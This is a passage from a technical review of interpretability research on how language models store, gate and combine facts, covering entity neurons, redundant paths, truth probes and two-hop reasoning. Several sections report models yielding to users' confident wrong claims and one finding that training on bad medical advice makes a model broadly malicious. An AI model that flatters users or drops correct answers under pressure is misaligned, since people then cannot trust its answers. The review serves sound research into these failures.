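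Neither problem would make reasoning look more robust, so the recovery in the first result is harder to attribute to them. This recovery matters for efforts to make a model forget something, because a model that no longer gives a fact directly may still reach it by reasoning.

### One neuron that controls recall of an entity

The masks divide knowledge by format, but some single neurons seem to affect all of a model's output about a subject. In *Friends and Grandmothers in Silico*, Yona, Barzilay and colleagues (2026) searched for such neurons for 200 well-known people, places and other entities. They call these neurons entity cells, after the "grandmother cell", a hypothetical brain cell that responds to one particular person.

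They gave models prompts such as "The origin of Donald Trump" and "The role of Donald Trump" and recorded every MLP neuron at the last token of the name. They measured each activation in standard deviations from the neuron's average on 399 general prompts, and called the result z. They then ranked the neurons by

stability = (average z)² / (standard deviation of z).

A neuron with an average z of 6 and a standard deviation of 1.5 across the prompts scores 36 / 1.5 = 24. A neuron with the same average but a standard deviation of 6 scores 36 / 6 = 6, because its response depends too much on what the prompt says about Trump.

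In Qwen2.5-7B, an open model from Alibaba, the top neuron was in the first six of 28 layers for 99 per cent of the entities. Most misspellings of "Barack Obama" led to the same neuron as the correct spelling, and "Paris" led to the same neuron in several scripts. Madrid and the football club Atlético de Madrid shared a neuron, so not every neuron was exclusive to one entity.

Yona and colleagues multiplied the activation of the Obama cell by −3. The model's score for recalling facts about Obama fell from 1.0 to 0.12, while its score for Trump stayed at 0.996. Of the 200 cells, 131 passed a test of this kind. Multiplying by a negative number does more than switch a neuron off, because it also adds the opposite of the neuron's usual signal. The result shows that the cell can control recall, but it is weaker evidence that the model needs the cell for recall.

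To test whether a single cell was enough to recover the answer, the researchers replaced the name in each question with "X" and gave X the average activations of many entities. They then set the missing entity's cell to a value based on its usual response to that entity. On 109 questions that the model could answer when the name was included, the correct answer was among the model's five most likely next tokens 63.3 per cent of the time. The rate was 1.8 per cent both when they left the average unchanged and when they set a different entity's cell instead. They chose the strength of the intervention separately for each entity, which probably raised the success rate.

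Other models gave weaker results. By a criterion applied to entities instead of questions, setting the cells worked for 75 of the 131 entities in *Qwen2.5-7B*, 23 of 37 in *OLMo-7B*, and only 5 of 40 in each of *Llama-3.1-8B* and *Mistral-7B*.

An MLP neuron can only add a multiple of one fixed vector to the residual stream, so the names of Obama's wife, party and birthplace most plausibly come from later weights that respond to this vector. Yona and colleagues therefore describe the cells as access points rather than stores.

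### Several paths to the same fact

A model may also have more than one way to turn a name into a fact. Hochman, Shapira and Goldberg (2026), in *Factual Retrieval in LLMs Is a Redundant, Distributed and Non-Contiguous Process*, asked which layers have to process a name before the model can use it. One of their prompts was "The mother tongue of Angela Merkel is". They passed Merkel's activations through a few chosen layers and gave each skipped layer the activations from the same prompt about Bill Gates. If the model still answered "German" rather than "English", it did not need the skipped layers to process Merkel's name.

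They built each path step by step, skipping as many layers as possible at each step. The path could go no further than the earliest layer after which the name needed no more processing. They did this for 2,000 prompts in each of two models, then repeated the search without that limit.

| | Llama 3.1 8B | Qwen3 8B |
|---|---|---|
| Average length of the first path | 5.9 steps | 8.0 steps |
| First paths that skip at least one layer | 33.1% | 78.6% |
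| Prompts with a different second path | 80.1% | 82.7% |
| Average length of the second path | 9.5 steps | 10.5 steps |
| Average layer where the second path ends | 13.9 | 18.1 |

The lengths count the initial word vectors as a step. For about a third of the prompts, joining the beginning of the first path to the end of the second also gave the right answer.

The second paths work when an investigator forces the model to use them, but Hochman and colleagues cannot say whether it uses them on an ordinary prompt. The depth of these paths depends on the method. When the skipped layers received a copy of Merkel's most recent activations instead of those for Gates, the average second path in Llama ended at layer 17.7. The paths consist of entire layers, each with thousands of neurons, so finding two paths does not show that the model has two copies of the fact.

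### Whether the three findings fit together

A single neuron could control every fact about France even if each answer format has its own separate parts, because the two could belong to different stages. An early neuron could identify the subject as France, the next layers could gather information about France, and later parts could turn this information into an answer in a particular format. The masks would never include the early neuron if all formats needed it, because the specificity term penalises any removal that harms other formats. Separate masks are therefore not evidence against a shared early neuron.

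A different problem arises if the model has a second path for recalling Paris. Removing one small set of parts should not make the model fail in that case, but a single mask could cut both paths at once. If removing part of the first path leaves the answer intact, the necessity term stays high, and the search can lower it by also marking part of the second.

*All Circuits Lead to Rome* (Chen, Jin and colleagues, 2026) gives an example of this kind of redundancy in GPT-2. The model had to complete sentences like "John and Mary went to the shop, and John gave a bag to" with "Mary" instead of "John". The researchers found three connections especially important for this task. Removing any one of them left accuracy at 99.8 per cent or higher, but removing any two reduced it to between 31 and 32 per cent.

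The findings are therefore compatible, but nobody has demonstrated all of them in the same network. Elhelo and colleagues studied OLMo-2 and Gemma-2 models, while the evidence for entity cells is strongest in Qwen2.5-7B and weak in Llama-3.1-8B. Hochman and colleagues used a version of Llama-3.1-8B to show redundancy. Applying all three methods to the same model and the same facts would show, for example, whether a mask cuts both paths to a fact.

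### A mask may isolate a route instead of a store

The masks of Elhelo and colleagues could meet all three criteria even in a network that stores each fact only once. Suppose such a network has one store for the capital of France and, for each format, a few neurons that lead from the prompt to this store. Removing the neurons for multiple choice would make the model fail when the question is multiple choice but not when it is open. Inserting their saved activations into a prompt without the word "France" would activate the store and produce "Paris". If other countries had their own neurons, the model's answers about their capitals would not change. The mask would then be necessary, sufficient and specific, even though it contained only neurons that lead to the store and not the store itself.

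Restoring a cluster could bring back an answer that the cluster doesn't store. For example, a single neuron, called an entity cell, can bring back an answer about a missing entity even though the answer most plausibly comes from weights elsewhere.

The search even favours such routes. A shared store would be necessary in every format, so marking it would increase the specificity term. The search would therefore avoid the store and mark whatever only one format uses, even without the rule that masks for different formats must be disjoint.

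Elhelo and colleagues reply that, given the specificity results, the masks' contents must depend on both the fact and the format. In their view, such a route already encodes which fact it serves, so their conclusion doesn't depend on the distinction between storing a fact and reading it out.

This reply rules out general routes but not a shared store. Removal leaves other formats intact, which shows only that any shared store lies outside the masks. The distinction between routes and a shared store also matters for editing, because a single change to a shared store can correct the fact in every format.

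But the objection also has a weakness. A network with a separate route for every fact in every format would need a very large number of routes. These might take up almost as much room as separate copies of the facts, so the network would gain little by keeping a single store.

One way to decide between shared and separate storage would be to reverse the specificity term and search for parts whose removal stops the network from recalling the capital of France in any format. Removing them would also have to leave other facts about France intact, such as its official language, because otherwise the search might only find an entity cell. A small set that met both conditions would be evidence that the formats share something specific to this fact. If repeated searches failed, separate storage would become more plausible.

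### Finding a subset because there are so many

The other part of the objection is that the search may find a suitable subset even if the network has no natural division there. There are about 2.6 × 10²³ ways to choose just 10 neurons from 1,000, and a language model has far more than 1,000. Gradient descent can adjust every number in the mask to satisfy the criteria without trying every subset.

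Chen and colleagues found two sets of connections in GPT-2, one of 1,158 and one of 1,289, that each completed the John-and-Mary sentences perfectly with all other connections switched off. Removing either set from the full model reduced accuracy to about 46 per cent, slightly worse than guessing between the two names. Each set was therefore both sufficient and necessary, but the two shared only 96 connections, a Jaccard overlap of 4.1 per cent. On eight other tasks, pairs of sets overlapped by 5 to 11 per cent.

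The researchers found these pairs by penalising the second search for reusing connections from the first. But searches without this penalty also found different connections. When they ran 20 searches for each task from different random starting points, only 0.3 to 1.0 per cent of the connections found by any search were found by all 20.

This makes low overlap between formats hard to interpret. When Elhelo and colleagues retrained their masks without requiring them to be disjoint, the masks for the same fact in different formats had an average overlap of 0.05 for neurons, compared with 0.004 for random sets. Two masks of 100 neurons with an overlap of 0.05 have about 10 in common. Such low overlap may not mean that the formats rely on almost entirely separate neurons, because two searches for the same fact in the same format might overlap just as little. Chen and colleagues studied connections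 in a much smaller model, so their figures cannot serve as the missing baseline for overlap within a format.

Elhelo and colleagues answer the concern about the search by pointing to their tests on new wordings and other facts. These tests make it unlikely that a mask merely fits the wordings it was trained on, but they do not rule out that other masks would also have passed. Some of the tests on other facts were also small. For one relation, only 17 facts qualified in *OLMo-2-7B*, which left about four for testing each mask.

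Dividing a task into narrower contexts may also make it easier to find separate subsets. When Chen and colleagues repeated their search with the three important connections forbidden, they could no longer find a good circuit for all the John-and-Mary sentences together. They did find good circuits when they searched separately for sentences where the first name was the answer and sentences where the second name was, even though people wouldn't normally think of the order of two names as a context with its own store of knowledge.

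### Controls that would answer the objection

The usual control is to compare a mask with random masks of the same size, as Bayazit and colleagues did. This rules out the possibility that removing any similar number of parts would have the same effect, but it is an easy test to pass. In *Many Circuits, One Mechanism*, each of 75 circuits did better than all 100 random sets of connections it was compared with.

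A stricter control would run the same search on an arbitrary target. An investigator could randomly split the wordings of an open question about the capital of France into two groups and train a mask to remove the answer "Paris" for one group but not the other. Another target could be a random combination, such as the capital of France in multiple choice and the capital of Japan in true-or-false statements. If the search isolated these targets as cleanly as it isolates one fact in one format, its success with real formats would be weak evidence of how the network stores facts.

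*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) recommends running the whole analysis on a network with random weights. The title refers to a study in which standard methods for analysing brain scans appeared to find responses to social situations in a dead fish. An untrained language model has not learned any capitals, so the search would have no correct answers to remove. The paper also suggests randomising only some of the layers or using a partly trained checkpoint, either of which would leave some facts to test.

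Repeating the search from different random starts would give a baseline for overlap. If masks for the same fact overlapped by 0.50 within a format but by 0.05 across formats, the search would be finding something stable that differs between formats. If both figures were 0.05, the low overlap across formats would not be evidence of separate storage. Elhelo and colleagues suggest a related test for future work, which is to exclude the parts in the first mask and search again for the same fact and format. This would help show whether the network has several usable sets of parts within one format.

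The choice of loss may affect how repeatable the masks are. In one method Chen and colleagues tested, two searches for the John-and-Mary task overlapped by as little as 0.06 when the loss depended only on the correct answer. When the loss measured how closely a circuit matched all of the model's output probabilities, the lowest overlap was 0.34. Elhelo and colleagues also look for masks that change or restore the probability of the correct answer, so a broader target might make their masks more repeatable.

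An investigator with several masks should not choose one only because it best reproduces the original model on the training questions. *Are We Recovering Mechanisms?* (2026) reports that such scores can rank a worse circuit above a better one of equal size. In one group of wrongly ranked pairs, the circuit with the better score did worse on new examples by an average of 11.75 percentage points.

A mask should also remain specific in contexts that were not used to train it. Because the specificity term covers every format in the experiment, the search favors masks that leave the other formats intact. The investigator could leave open questions out of the loss when training a mask for multiple choice, then check whether removing the parts it selects affects open questions. If the model could still answer them, the separation would not come from the penalty alone. If it could not, that would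 suggest that the two formats normally rely on common parts and that the penalty had steered the search around them.

Finally, the method needs testing on networks whose organisation is known. Howe and Wingate's small models could be a starting point, because copying a trained model's word vectors gives several vocabularies access to the same knowledge. If the mask search still found a separate set for each vocabulary in these models, those sets would be routes from the words to a common store.

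## Checking whether what the model represents as true changes with context

Researchers look for a signal in the activations that separates true statements from false ones, and check whether it changes with the context. They need this signal because when a model playing a character outputs Lyon as the capital of France, neither its reply nor a mask can show whether it still represents Paris as the right answer.

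### Reading the scores of a truth probe

A truth probe is a linear classifier that learns to tell true statements from false ones by their activations. An investigator runs statements such as "Paris is the capital of France" and "Lyon is the capital of France" through the model and saves one activation vector h for each, often from the last token at a middle layer. Logistic regression then finds weights w and a constant b so that

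score = w₁h₁ + w₂h₂ + … + wₙhₙ + b

tends to be positive for true statements and negative for false ones.

To track changes over a conversation, the investigator freezes the probe and inserts the same statements after each exchange. Each test should use a fresh copy of the conversation so that the inserted statements don't become part of the context for later tests.

Suppose a probe gives a true statement a score of +1.2 and a false one −1.0 at the start of a conversation. Ten exchanges later, the scores are −0.8 and −3.0. With a threshold of zero, the probe now classifies both as false. But both scores fell by 2.0, so the true statement still scores 2.2 higher. If the scores had instead moved to −0.8 and +0.9, the true statement would score 1.7 lower, and the order would have reversed. Comparing true and false statements at the same point in the conversation distinguishes a reversal from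 a shift in all the scores. Statements on unrelated topics serve as a control, because if their order reverses too, the probe may have stopped working in long contexts.

### Scores that reverse during a conversation

In *Linear representations in language models can change dramatically over a conversation*, Lampinen, Li and colleagues (2026) applied this method to Google's 27-billion-parameter Gemma 3 model. They inserted each answer to a yes-or-no question in turn and read the activations at "Yes" or "No", so the probe could score even the answer the model would not have given. Their margin is the factual answer's score minus the other answer's score, summed over all the questions. A negative margin means that the non-factual answers have the higher total score.

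They first told the model in a prompt that today is "opposite day" and gave it two examples of inverted answers. The model's accuracy on general questions fell from 99.0 to 11.8 per cent, and the margin turned negative. The probe might have been tracking the answer the situation called for, which is normally the true one. The researchers therefore trained a second probe on questions from both ordinary and opposite-day prompts, labelled by the facts in both cases, and used it from then on.

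They then replayed two conversations to the model as if it had taken part in them. One was a published conversation in which another model discussed whether it was conscious. In the other, the model explained the spiritual power of chakras and eventually described itself as a god. The table gives the accuracy of Gemma's answers.

| Questions about | No conversation | After consciousness | After chakras |
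|---|---|---|---|
| General facts | 99.0% | 95.0% | 95.0% |
| The model's identity | 90.0% | 86.7% | 63.3% |
| Consciousness | 86.4% | 36.4% | – |
| Chakras | 77.8% | – | 0% |

The truth scores followed a similar pattern. The margin for general questions stayed roughly the same, while the margin for questions on the topic of the conversation became negative. In the consciousness conversation, all the scores drifted downwards, but their order also reversed. The chakras result is easier to interpret, because whether a model has subjective experiences is open to dispute.

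The scores changed in much the same way whether or not Gemma itself had written the replies in the consciousness conversation. They also reversed in the 12-billion-parameter version, though less strongly, and changed little in the 4-billion-parameter version.

In a script in which two copies of a model argued about whether they were conscious, the margin also swung back and forth each time the speaker changed. After the chakras conversation, the researchers added an exchange in which the user asked for a review and the model criticised its earlier answers. The margin recovered substantially but did not become positive.

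Stories changed the scores far less than the conversations did. A story about a civilisation inside the sun, written at the user's request, barely changed them, while one about a conscious language model also named Gemma had a larger effect. Lampinen and colleagues suggest that playing a part matters more than reading about one. But the stories also differed from the conversations in content, so the comparison does not isolate the effect of the fictional framing.

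The effect of steering, which means adding a chosen direction to the activations while the model runs, also depended on the conversation. Lampinen and colleagues used a direction that predicts a "Yes" just before the model answers. With no conversation, adding it made Gemma more likely to answer "Yes" to the questions about chakras, but after the chakras conversation, it made "No" more likely. On the consciousness questions, steering had much the same effect in both contexts. The experiment shows that an intervention checked in one context can have the opposite effect in another. It doesn't show that the truth scores cause the answers, because the truth probe used a different direction.

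### Whether a probe carries over

A reversal is informative only if the probe measures the same thing in the new context as in the old one. Researchers usually test this with AUROC, the probability that the probe gives a randomly chosen true statement a higher score than a randomly chosen false one. A value of 1 means perfect separation, 0.5 means chance performance, and 0 means a complete reversal. AUROC doesn't change if the new context shifts every score by the same amount.

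Ying, Ravfogel and colleagues (2026), in *The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis*, trained probes on five kinds of truth in Llama 3.3 70B, including definitions, facts about the world, and facts within fiction. Each probe worked well on the other four kinds. But the probes scored about 0.55, little better than chance, when the model had abandoned its own answer to agree with a user who claimed expertise. A probe trained on all the data worked in every case, so a probe's failure to transfer does not show that the model has no common signal for truth.

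The model may not use the common signal when it answers. When Ying and colleagues steered Llama 3.1 8B along directions specific to one domain, the log probability of correct answers relative to wrong ones rose by 0.05 on average. Steering along the general direction lowered it by 0.07. These effects are small, but they fit the researchers' suggestion that a general probe may combine several specific signals, and that only the specific ones influence the answer.

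*The Geometries of Truth Are Orthogonal Across Tasks* (2025) reports that probes for different tasks mostly point in very different directions and transfer only between similar tasks, such as two sets of trivia questions. However, two probes can point in very different directions and still give similar scores. Suppose two probes have the weights (1, 5) and (1, −5). Their cosine similarity is −24/26 = −0.92, so they look almost opposite. But if the first activation has a variance of 1 and the second a variance of only 0.001, the second hardly affects either probe's score. Weighting each dimension by its variance gives a similarity of 0.975/1.025 = 0.95. Ying and colleagues found that a weighted similarity of this kind accounted for 98 per cent of the variation in how well probes transferred, compared with 56 per cent for the ordinary cosine.

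Probe results also depend on the layer. In *Testing the Limits of Truth Directions in LLMs* (2026), probes separated simple true and false statements almost perfectly from the fourth layer onwards. On the same statements with "not" added, probes from layers 4 to 10 had an AUROC close to 0, but the problem disappeared in the middle layers. A probe on an early layer could therefore appear to detect a reversal in what the model represents as true when only the grammar had changed.

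Probes seem to transfer more easily to a new subject than to a new social situation. In *Rift* (2026), a probe for lies transferred perfectly between geography, science and history, although the test used only one small model and 12 facts per subject. Probes also seem to transfer well across formats. *Probing the Geometry of Truth* (2025) found that probes trained on plain factual statements generally did better on a set of exam questions than probes trained on those questions.

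Probes are also harder to interpret in conversations, because a probe may respond to whether the model is sticking to an answer. In *Not One Belief*, Tran (2026) trained probes on models' first answers to short factual questions and tracked the scores after the user replied. In Qwen2.5-7B, the score rose when the model corrected a wrong answer, as a measure of truth should, but it also rose for 79 of 80 questions where the model repeated its wrong answer. The pattern held for new questions in this model and had some support in Llama-3-8B, but it did not hold up in four other models.

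### Stated beliefs after debate and reading

Geng, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Accumulating Context Changes the Beliefs of Language Models*, studied longer and more ordinary tasks and measured only the models' behaviour. They asked a model for its position, gave it a task that filled its context, and asked again. In the debate tasks, two models took opposite sides on moral dilemmas and on requests that raised safety concerns. In the persuasion tasks, one model tried to convince another over ten rounds. Other models read up to 80,000 words by or about political and historical figures, or researched them online, and then answered 51 political questions.

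The table shows how often the models switched between two opposing positions. The persuasion figures are for arguments based on information.

| Model | Debate | Persuasion | Reading | Research |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 54.7% | 72.7% | 13.5% | 1.7% |
| Claude 4 Sonnet | 24.9% | 27.2% | 18.4% | 10.6% |
| DeepSeek V3.1 | 44.4% | 37.8% | 12.2% | 10.1% |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 24.4% | 24.4% | 6.7% | 5.3% |
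| Grok 4 | – | – | 27.2% | 10.8% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | – | – | 13.0% | 9.5% |

The rates include any switches that would have happened if the researchers had simply asked twice. A conversation of the same length on an unrelated topic would provide a baseline.

Geng and colleagues also gave the models tasks in which each available action implied a position, as choosing a vegan restaurant might. After debates, GPT-5 changed its actions (40.6 per cent) less often than its stated positions, while Claude 4 Sonnet changed its actions (40.0 per cent) more often than its stated positions. During persuasion, stated positions changed within the first few rounds, but actions kept changing as the conversation continued. What a model says can differ from what it does, as in Egan's case of the chess player who plays well and advises badly.

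Geng and colleagues masked the sentences most closely related to each question to find out what in the reading caused the changes. On three conservative texts, Grok 4 switched in 90.0 per cent of cases with the full text and in 83.3 to 90.0 per cent with up to 200 sentences masked. They conclude that the framing of the whole text matters more than specific information. But Grok 4 also switched in 90.0 per cent of cases when it read only the 50 most relevant sentences. Either part of the text was enough to cause switching, so the masking results do not show that the masked sentences had no influence.

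### Two stored answers to one question

Context can select among a model's stored beliefs only if the model has stored more than one. Pham, Borkakoty and Hou (2026), in *Where Knowledge Collides*, trained models that were likely to have done so. They invented 2,000 people and wrote two biographies for half of them, differing in only one detail, such as the person's university, and one biography for each of the rest. They continued training four models (one to four billion parameters) on these biographies, and trained comparison models on a version without the contradictions.

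The researchers then used the logit lens, which converts the residual stream at each layer into a prediction of the next token. In GPT-2 XL, which has 48 layers, the contradictory and comparison models became more certain at the same pace until layer 40. After that, the comparison model kept converging on a single answer, while the contradictory model became less certain. The other three architectures also showed the conflict only in their last few layers.

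Pham and colleagues tried to switch the answer by amplifying the 30 attention heads that contributed most to the university or employer the model had not named. This worked in 84 to 99 per cent of cases, depending on the model. When they repeated the experiment with texts about real subjects, it worked in 48 to 78 per cent. Fewer heads supported only one of the two answers when the subjects were real, perhaps because both answers had already appeared in many other texts the models were trained on.

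The researchers also looked for heads that took part in at least half of the conflicts. Patching these heads switched the answer in at most 52 per cent of the invented cases and 29 per cent of the real ones. They suggest that separate circuits retrieve the two answers and that the stronger signal determines the output. They intervened only on attention heads, though, and a head near the output may pass on an answer that MLPs supplied earlier. Pham and colleagues also did not tie either biography to a particular context. Their models probably held two competing answers, but the experiment does not test whether changing the context changes which one the model gives.

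### Stored beliefs, a character or new evidence

A rise in the truth score of a false claim about chakras could have at least three explanations. The model may have learned conflicting claims from sceptical and spiritual texts, and the conversation may lead it to draw on the spiritual ones. It may be representing what a character in the conversation would say. Or it may be treating the conversation as evidence that the claim is true.

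The table gives a control for each pair. In each case the investigator would measure both answers and truth scores.

| Explanations to separate | Control | What each predicts |
|---|---|---|
| Stored beliefs and a character | Train the model on two conflicting answers, each in its own context. Then assign a character who would give a third. | Selection favours one of the trained answers; role-play favours the third. |
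| A character and new evidence | Present the same text once as the model's own words and once as a transcript of strangers. | Role-play changes the scores mainly in the first case; updating changes them about equally in both. |
| Stored beliefs and new evidence | State an invented fact in the prompt. Separately, change only the language or format of a question about a known fact. | Updating responds to the invented fact; selection can respond to the change of language or format. |

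Sturgeon, Africa and Black (2026), in *When Role-playing, Do Models Believe What They Say?*, tested role-play most directly. They had Llama 3.3 70B play historical figures such as Darwin and scored false claims that people of the time accepted, such as the claim that a luminiferous aether transmits light. For comparison, they used false claims on the same topics that the figure would have rejected. On a scale where the average false statement scores 0 and the average true one scores 1, training the model on 300 answers in character raised the score of the accepted falsehoods by only 0.05. When asked whether it was sure, the model stood by these falsehoods 14.2 per cent of the time, compared with 64.9 per cent for true claims that the figure would also have accepted.

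Training a model on bad medical advice, which can make it malicious far beyond medicine, raised the probe's score by 0.28 on false claims that denied or excused historical atrocities. The probe can therefore detect larger changes, so the small effect of role-play was not simply due to an unresponsive probe.

Sturgeon and colleagues also trained a probe to separate the falsehoods a character would accept from those he would reject. The probe's direction was almost perpendicular to the truth direction (cosine −0.003). This suggests that investigators can measure what a character would say separately from what the model represents as true, although the ordinary cosine has the weakness described above. A change along only the probe's direction would suggest that the model is role-playing and that what it represents as true has not changed.

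Their results seem to conflict with those of Lampinen and colleagues, who saw complete reversals. The two experiments used different models, and a role that builds up over a conversation may have a deeper effect than one assigned by a prompt or by training on short answers. Running both experiments on the same model would help separate these explanations.

The staged argument about consciousness is better evidence for role-play than for a lasting update, because the margin swung back whenever the speaker changed. But each speaker also added new arguments, so the model could have been updating on the latest one. Swapping the speakers' names while keeping the text the same would distinguish these explanations. *Three Regimes of Context-Parametric Conflict* (2026) shows that the way a prompt presents an earlier answer can matter. GPT-5.5 followed a contradicting text 98.2 per cent of the time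 when the prompt merely claimed that the model had given a certain answer earlier, but 84.0 per cent of the time when that answer was part of a real exchange.

An investigator can also check whether the model's role changed. *Do Linear Probes Generalize Better in Persona Coordinates?* (2026) describes earlier work that found a direction that tracks how strongly a model is acting as its default assistant. If truth scores reversed while the model's position along this direction stayed constant, role-play would be a less likely explanation.

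A model that updates on evidence should also respond more to good evidence than to bad. Of 81 questions that Qwen2.5-7B still answered wrongly after the user asked again, Tran found that further requests to answer corrected only two, while stating the correct answer corrected 75 to 95 per cent. But stating a plausible wrong answer also overturned many correct answers, which looks more like following the user than weighing evidence. Claude Sonnet 4.6 was more selective. *Anatomy of LLM Sycophancy* (2026) estimates that a user's confident opinion increased how often the model changed its answer by 45.5 percentage points more when that answer was wrong than when it was right.

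These controls don't show where the answers are stored, because a probe reads activations, not weights. One set of weights could supply "Paris" in every context, while later layers represent "Lyon" as the right reply for the character. To test whether the model selects between separate stores, an investigator would have to find the parts that supply "Lyon", disable them, and see whether the truth scores still reverse.

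## Testing whether separately learned facts can be combined

A network that stores facts in separate parts may still be able to combine them. To test this, researchers train a model on one document that says A leads to B and another that says B leads to C, then ask a question that requires it to get from A to C. The model must answer without writing out any reasoning. Researchers call this a two-hop question and B the bridge.

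In *Lessons from Studying Two-Hop Latent Reasoning*, Balesni, Korbak and Evans (2024) taught models facts about invented married couples. For example, they taught models that Russ is married to Hay and, separately, that Hay was born in a city called Showing. They then asked the models which city Russ's spouse was born in.

### Controls and a baseline

A wrong answer is informative only if the model knows both facts, so the investigator also asks about each one separately. Because of the reversal curse, all questions should follow the direction the model learned the facts in.

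A right answer shows that a model combined two facts only if the model has no shortcut from A to C. For example, a model asked for the spouse of the performer of "Imagine" could name Yoko Ono without retrieving John Lennon, because many texts mention her together with the song. Invented facts prevent this as long as no training text mentions A and C together. A model could still lower its loss slightly by favouring common answers, so Balesni and colleagues compared its loss on the right answers with its loss on the same answers shuffled among the questions.

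The investigator also repeats the two-hop question and lets the model reason in writing. If the model then answers correctly, it has both facts and can handle the question. But it might not have access to the same parameters when it answers directly, since a model reasoning in writing can also use parts that serve other tasks.

Even a model that combines facts perfectly will fail when it cannot recall one of them. If it recalls the first fact 90 per cent of the time and the second 80 per cent of the time, and the two are independent, it recalls both 0.9 × 0.8 = 72 per cent of the time. Perfect combination would therefore produce a two-hop score of 72 per cent. A score of 36 per cent would mean that the model answers only half of the questions for which it recalls both facts, which suggests that it often fails to combine them.

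Recall of the two facts may not be independent, because a model that can recall one fact about a person can often recall others. With the same two rates, it could recall both facts anywhere from 70 to 80 per cent of the time. Guessing can also raise the score. On questions with four options, a model that recalled both facts 72 per cent of the time and otherwise chose at random would score 0.72 + 0.28 × 0.25 = 79 per cent.

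A more direct method is to count only the questions for which the model gets both single facts right. *Layer-Order Inversion* (Liu, Liu and colleagues, 2026) did this with questions about real facts. Llama 3 8B got both single facts right for 1,029 two-hop questions and answered 609 of those questions correctly, or 59 per cent. For GPT-J, an older model with six billion parameters, the figure was 44 per cent. Some of these correct answers may come from shortcuts rather than from combining the two facts, since real facts may appear together in the training data.

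### Facts from separate documents

Balesni and colleagues created 693 pairs of linked facts. For 450 pairs, the training data contained the individual facts and the two-hop question with its answer, to give the models practice in combining facts. For the other 243, it contained only the individual facts. The researchers wrote every question and answer in 30 wordings, trained Llama 3 8B, Qwen 2.5 7B, GPT-4o mini and GPT-4o on this data, and tested the models on two-hop questions about the 243 pairs.

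All four models recalled the single facts. They did well on the two-hop questions when they could reason in writing, but scored at chance when they could not. In the two open models, the loss on the right answers stayed close to the loss on shuffled answers throughout training.

The result changed when only one of the facts was invented. For instance, the researchers taught Llama 3 8B that a fictional person's favourite programming language was Scala, then asked who created that person's favourite language. Across 17 sets of facts, the model recalled more than 99 per cent of the invented facts and about 65 per cent of the real ones, so it could have scored about 64 per cent by combining the facts it recalled. It scored about 20 per cent, which was still clearly above chance, and no training text could have linked the fictional people to the answers.

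Context gating does not easily explain these two results. In the experiment where the model failed to combine two facts, it had learned both in the same format, in the same training run and about the same fictional world. In the experiment where it succeeded, it had learned one fact from a small set of invented sentences and the other from the ordinary text of its original training. If context decided which facts a model could combine, the facts in the first experiment should have been easier to combine.

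Llama 3 8B also scored above zero with two invented facts when both appeared in the same training document or in the prompt. Neither result is strong evidence that a model can combine separately stored facts. Training on a shared document lets the model learn to predict Showing directly from Russ. When both facts are in the prompt, the model can use attention to find them without retrieving anything from its weights.

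Combining facts can be difficult even when they are all in the prompt. *Physics of Language Models* (2026) describes a test with three birth years, three statements that one person was born in the same year as another, and a question that requires combining one birth year with one statement. Only transformers with eight billion parameters, trained on a trillion tokens, did better than the 33.3 per cent expected from guessing. They scored about 50 per cent, and most of this advantage disappeared when the prompt included 500 tokens of background text. A model can therefore fail a two-hop question because it is bad at combining facts, wherever they are stored.

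### Facts that have never been part of a chain

Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Why Knowing Both Hops Is Not Enough*, studied what training a model needs before it can combine facts. They trained an eight-layer transformer from scratch on 40,000 facts about abstract symbols and about 274,000 two-hop questions, each combining two of those facts. The training data included every fact on its own, but 5 per cent of the facts never appeared in a two-hop question. The researchers then tested the model on new two-hop questions, grouped by whether each of the two facts had appeared in a two-hop question during training.

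| First fact used in chains | Second fact used in chains | Standard model | Looped model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yes | Yes | Perfect after long training | 100% |
| No | Yes | Improves later in training | 97% |
| Yes | No | Near chance | 97% |
| No | No | Near chance | 84% |

The standard model could use a fact it had never seen in a chain as the first step, but not as the second. By layer 5, it had completed the first step and represented the bridge, the entity that links the two facts. Late in training, the model usually still gave the right answer when researchers replaced this representation with one from a different fact that led to the same bridge.

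Zhang and colleagues attribute the failure to what the upper layers learn from single facts. When a model learns that Hay was born in Showing, its lower layers can turn "Hay" into "Showing", and the upper layers only have to pass the result to the output. This doesn't train the upper layers to look up the birthplace from an internal representation of Hay, which a two-hop question requires. In support of this, a linear map from layer 5 predicted the final activations almost perfectly for single facts but less well for two-hop questions.

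The looped model passes its activations through the same four layers twice, so the second step can use the same weights that handle a single fact. The standard model effectively needs a fact stored in two places, one for each step. Its storage is therefore compartmentalised by the fact's position in a chain, instead of by format or language. Looping also made the internal representation of the bridge resemble the one the model forms when the bridge's name is in the prompt, with a cosine similarity of 0.81, compared with about 0 in the standard model.

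Looping does not always solve the problem. In Zhang and Chen (2026), *Latent Fact Composition under Next-Token Training*, a looped transformer trained to predict every token, as language models are, answered almost none of the questions whose bridge had never appeared in a chain. The researchers also tested a design that passes the bridge to the second loop as a word vector. Two of its three variants were almost perfectly accurate when trained to predict only the answers. With training on every token, however, accuracy rose and then declined. The model still recalled both facts, and the decline came from the second step.

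*Multi-Hop Knowledge Composition is Bound by Pretraining Exposure* (Karmim, Martí and colleagues, 2026) studied the same problem using text in ordinary language. They trained GPT-2 models from scratch on biographies of 100,000 invented people, each with one friend and one enemy. After further training on questions about single facts, a model correctly answered at least 97 per cent of those questions but only about 1 per cent of two-hop questions, such as when a person's friend was born.

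The researchers then tried nine mixtures of additional training data about one group of people, eight of which included two-hop statements. The best mixture raised two-hop accuracy for this group to 76 per cent, but accuracy for everyone else stayed at 1 to 2 per cent with all nine mixtures. Poor recall does not explain the low accuracy. With the best mixture, the model still correctly answered 82 per cent of the single questions about the other people, which would permit a two-hop score of roughly 67 per cent (0.82 × 0.82).

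Adding texts that always named the friend did not help on its own. Adding texts that left out the name did help, but those texts linked a person directly to the friend's birthday, so some of the 76 per cent may reflect this shortcut. Accuracy on three-hop questions stayed near 1 per cent, even for people in the added texts. Karmim and colleagues conclude that the models learned associations specific to certain people rather than a reusable way to combine facts.

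They also conclude that a model cannot combine facts about a person unless that person appeared in chains during pretraining. This is too strong if it means that both facts need such exposure. The people outside the added texts had friends and enemies only among themselves, so their chains always combined two unexposed facts. Zhang and colleagues' results suggest that exposure matters more for the second fact. This also fits the programming-language experiment, in which the invented fact came first and the real fact had probably served as a second step in ordinary text.

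### Storing a fact at the right depth

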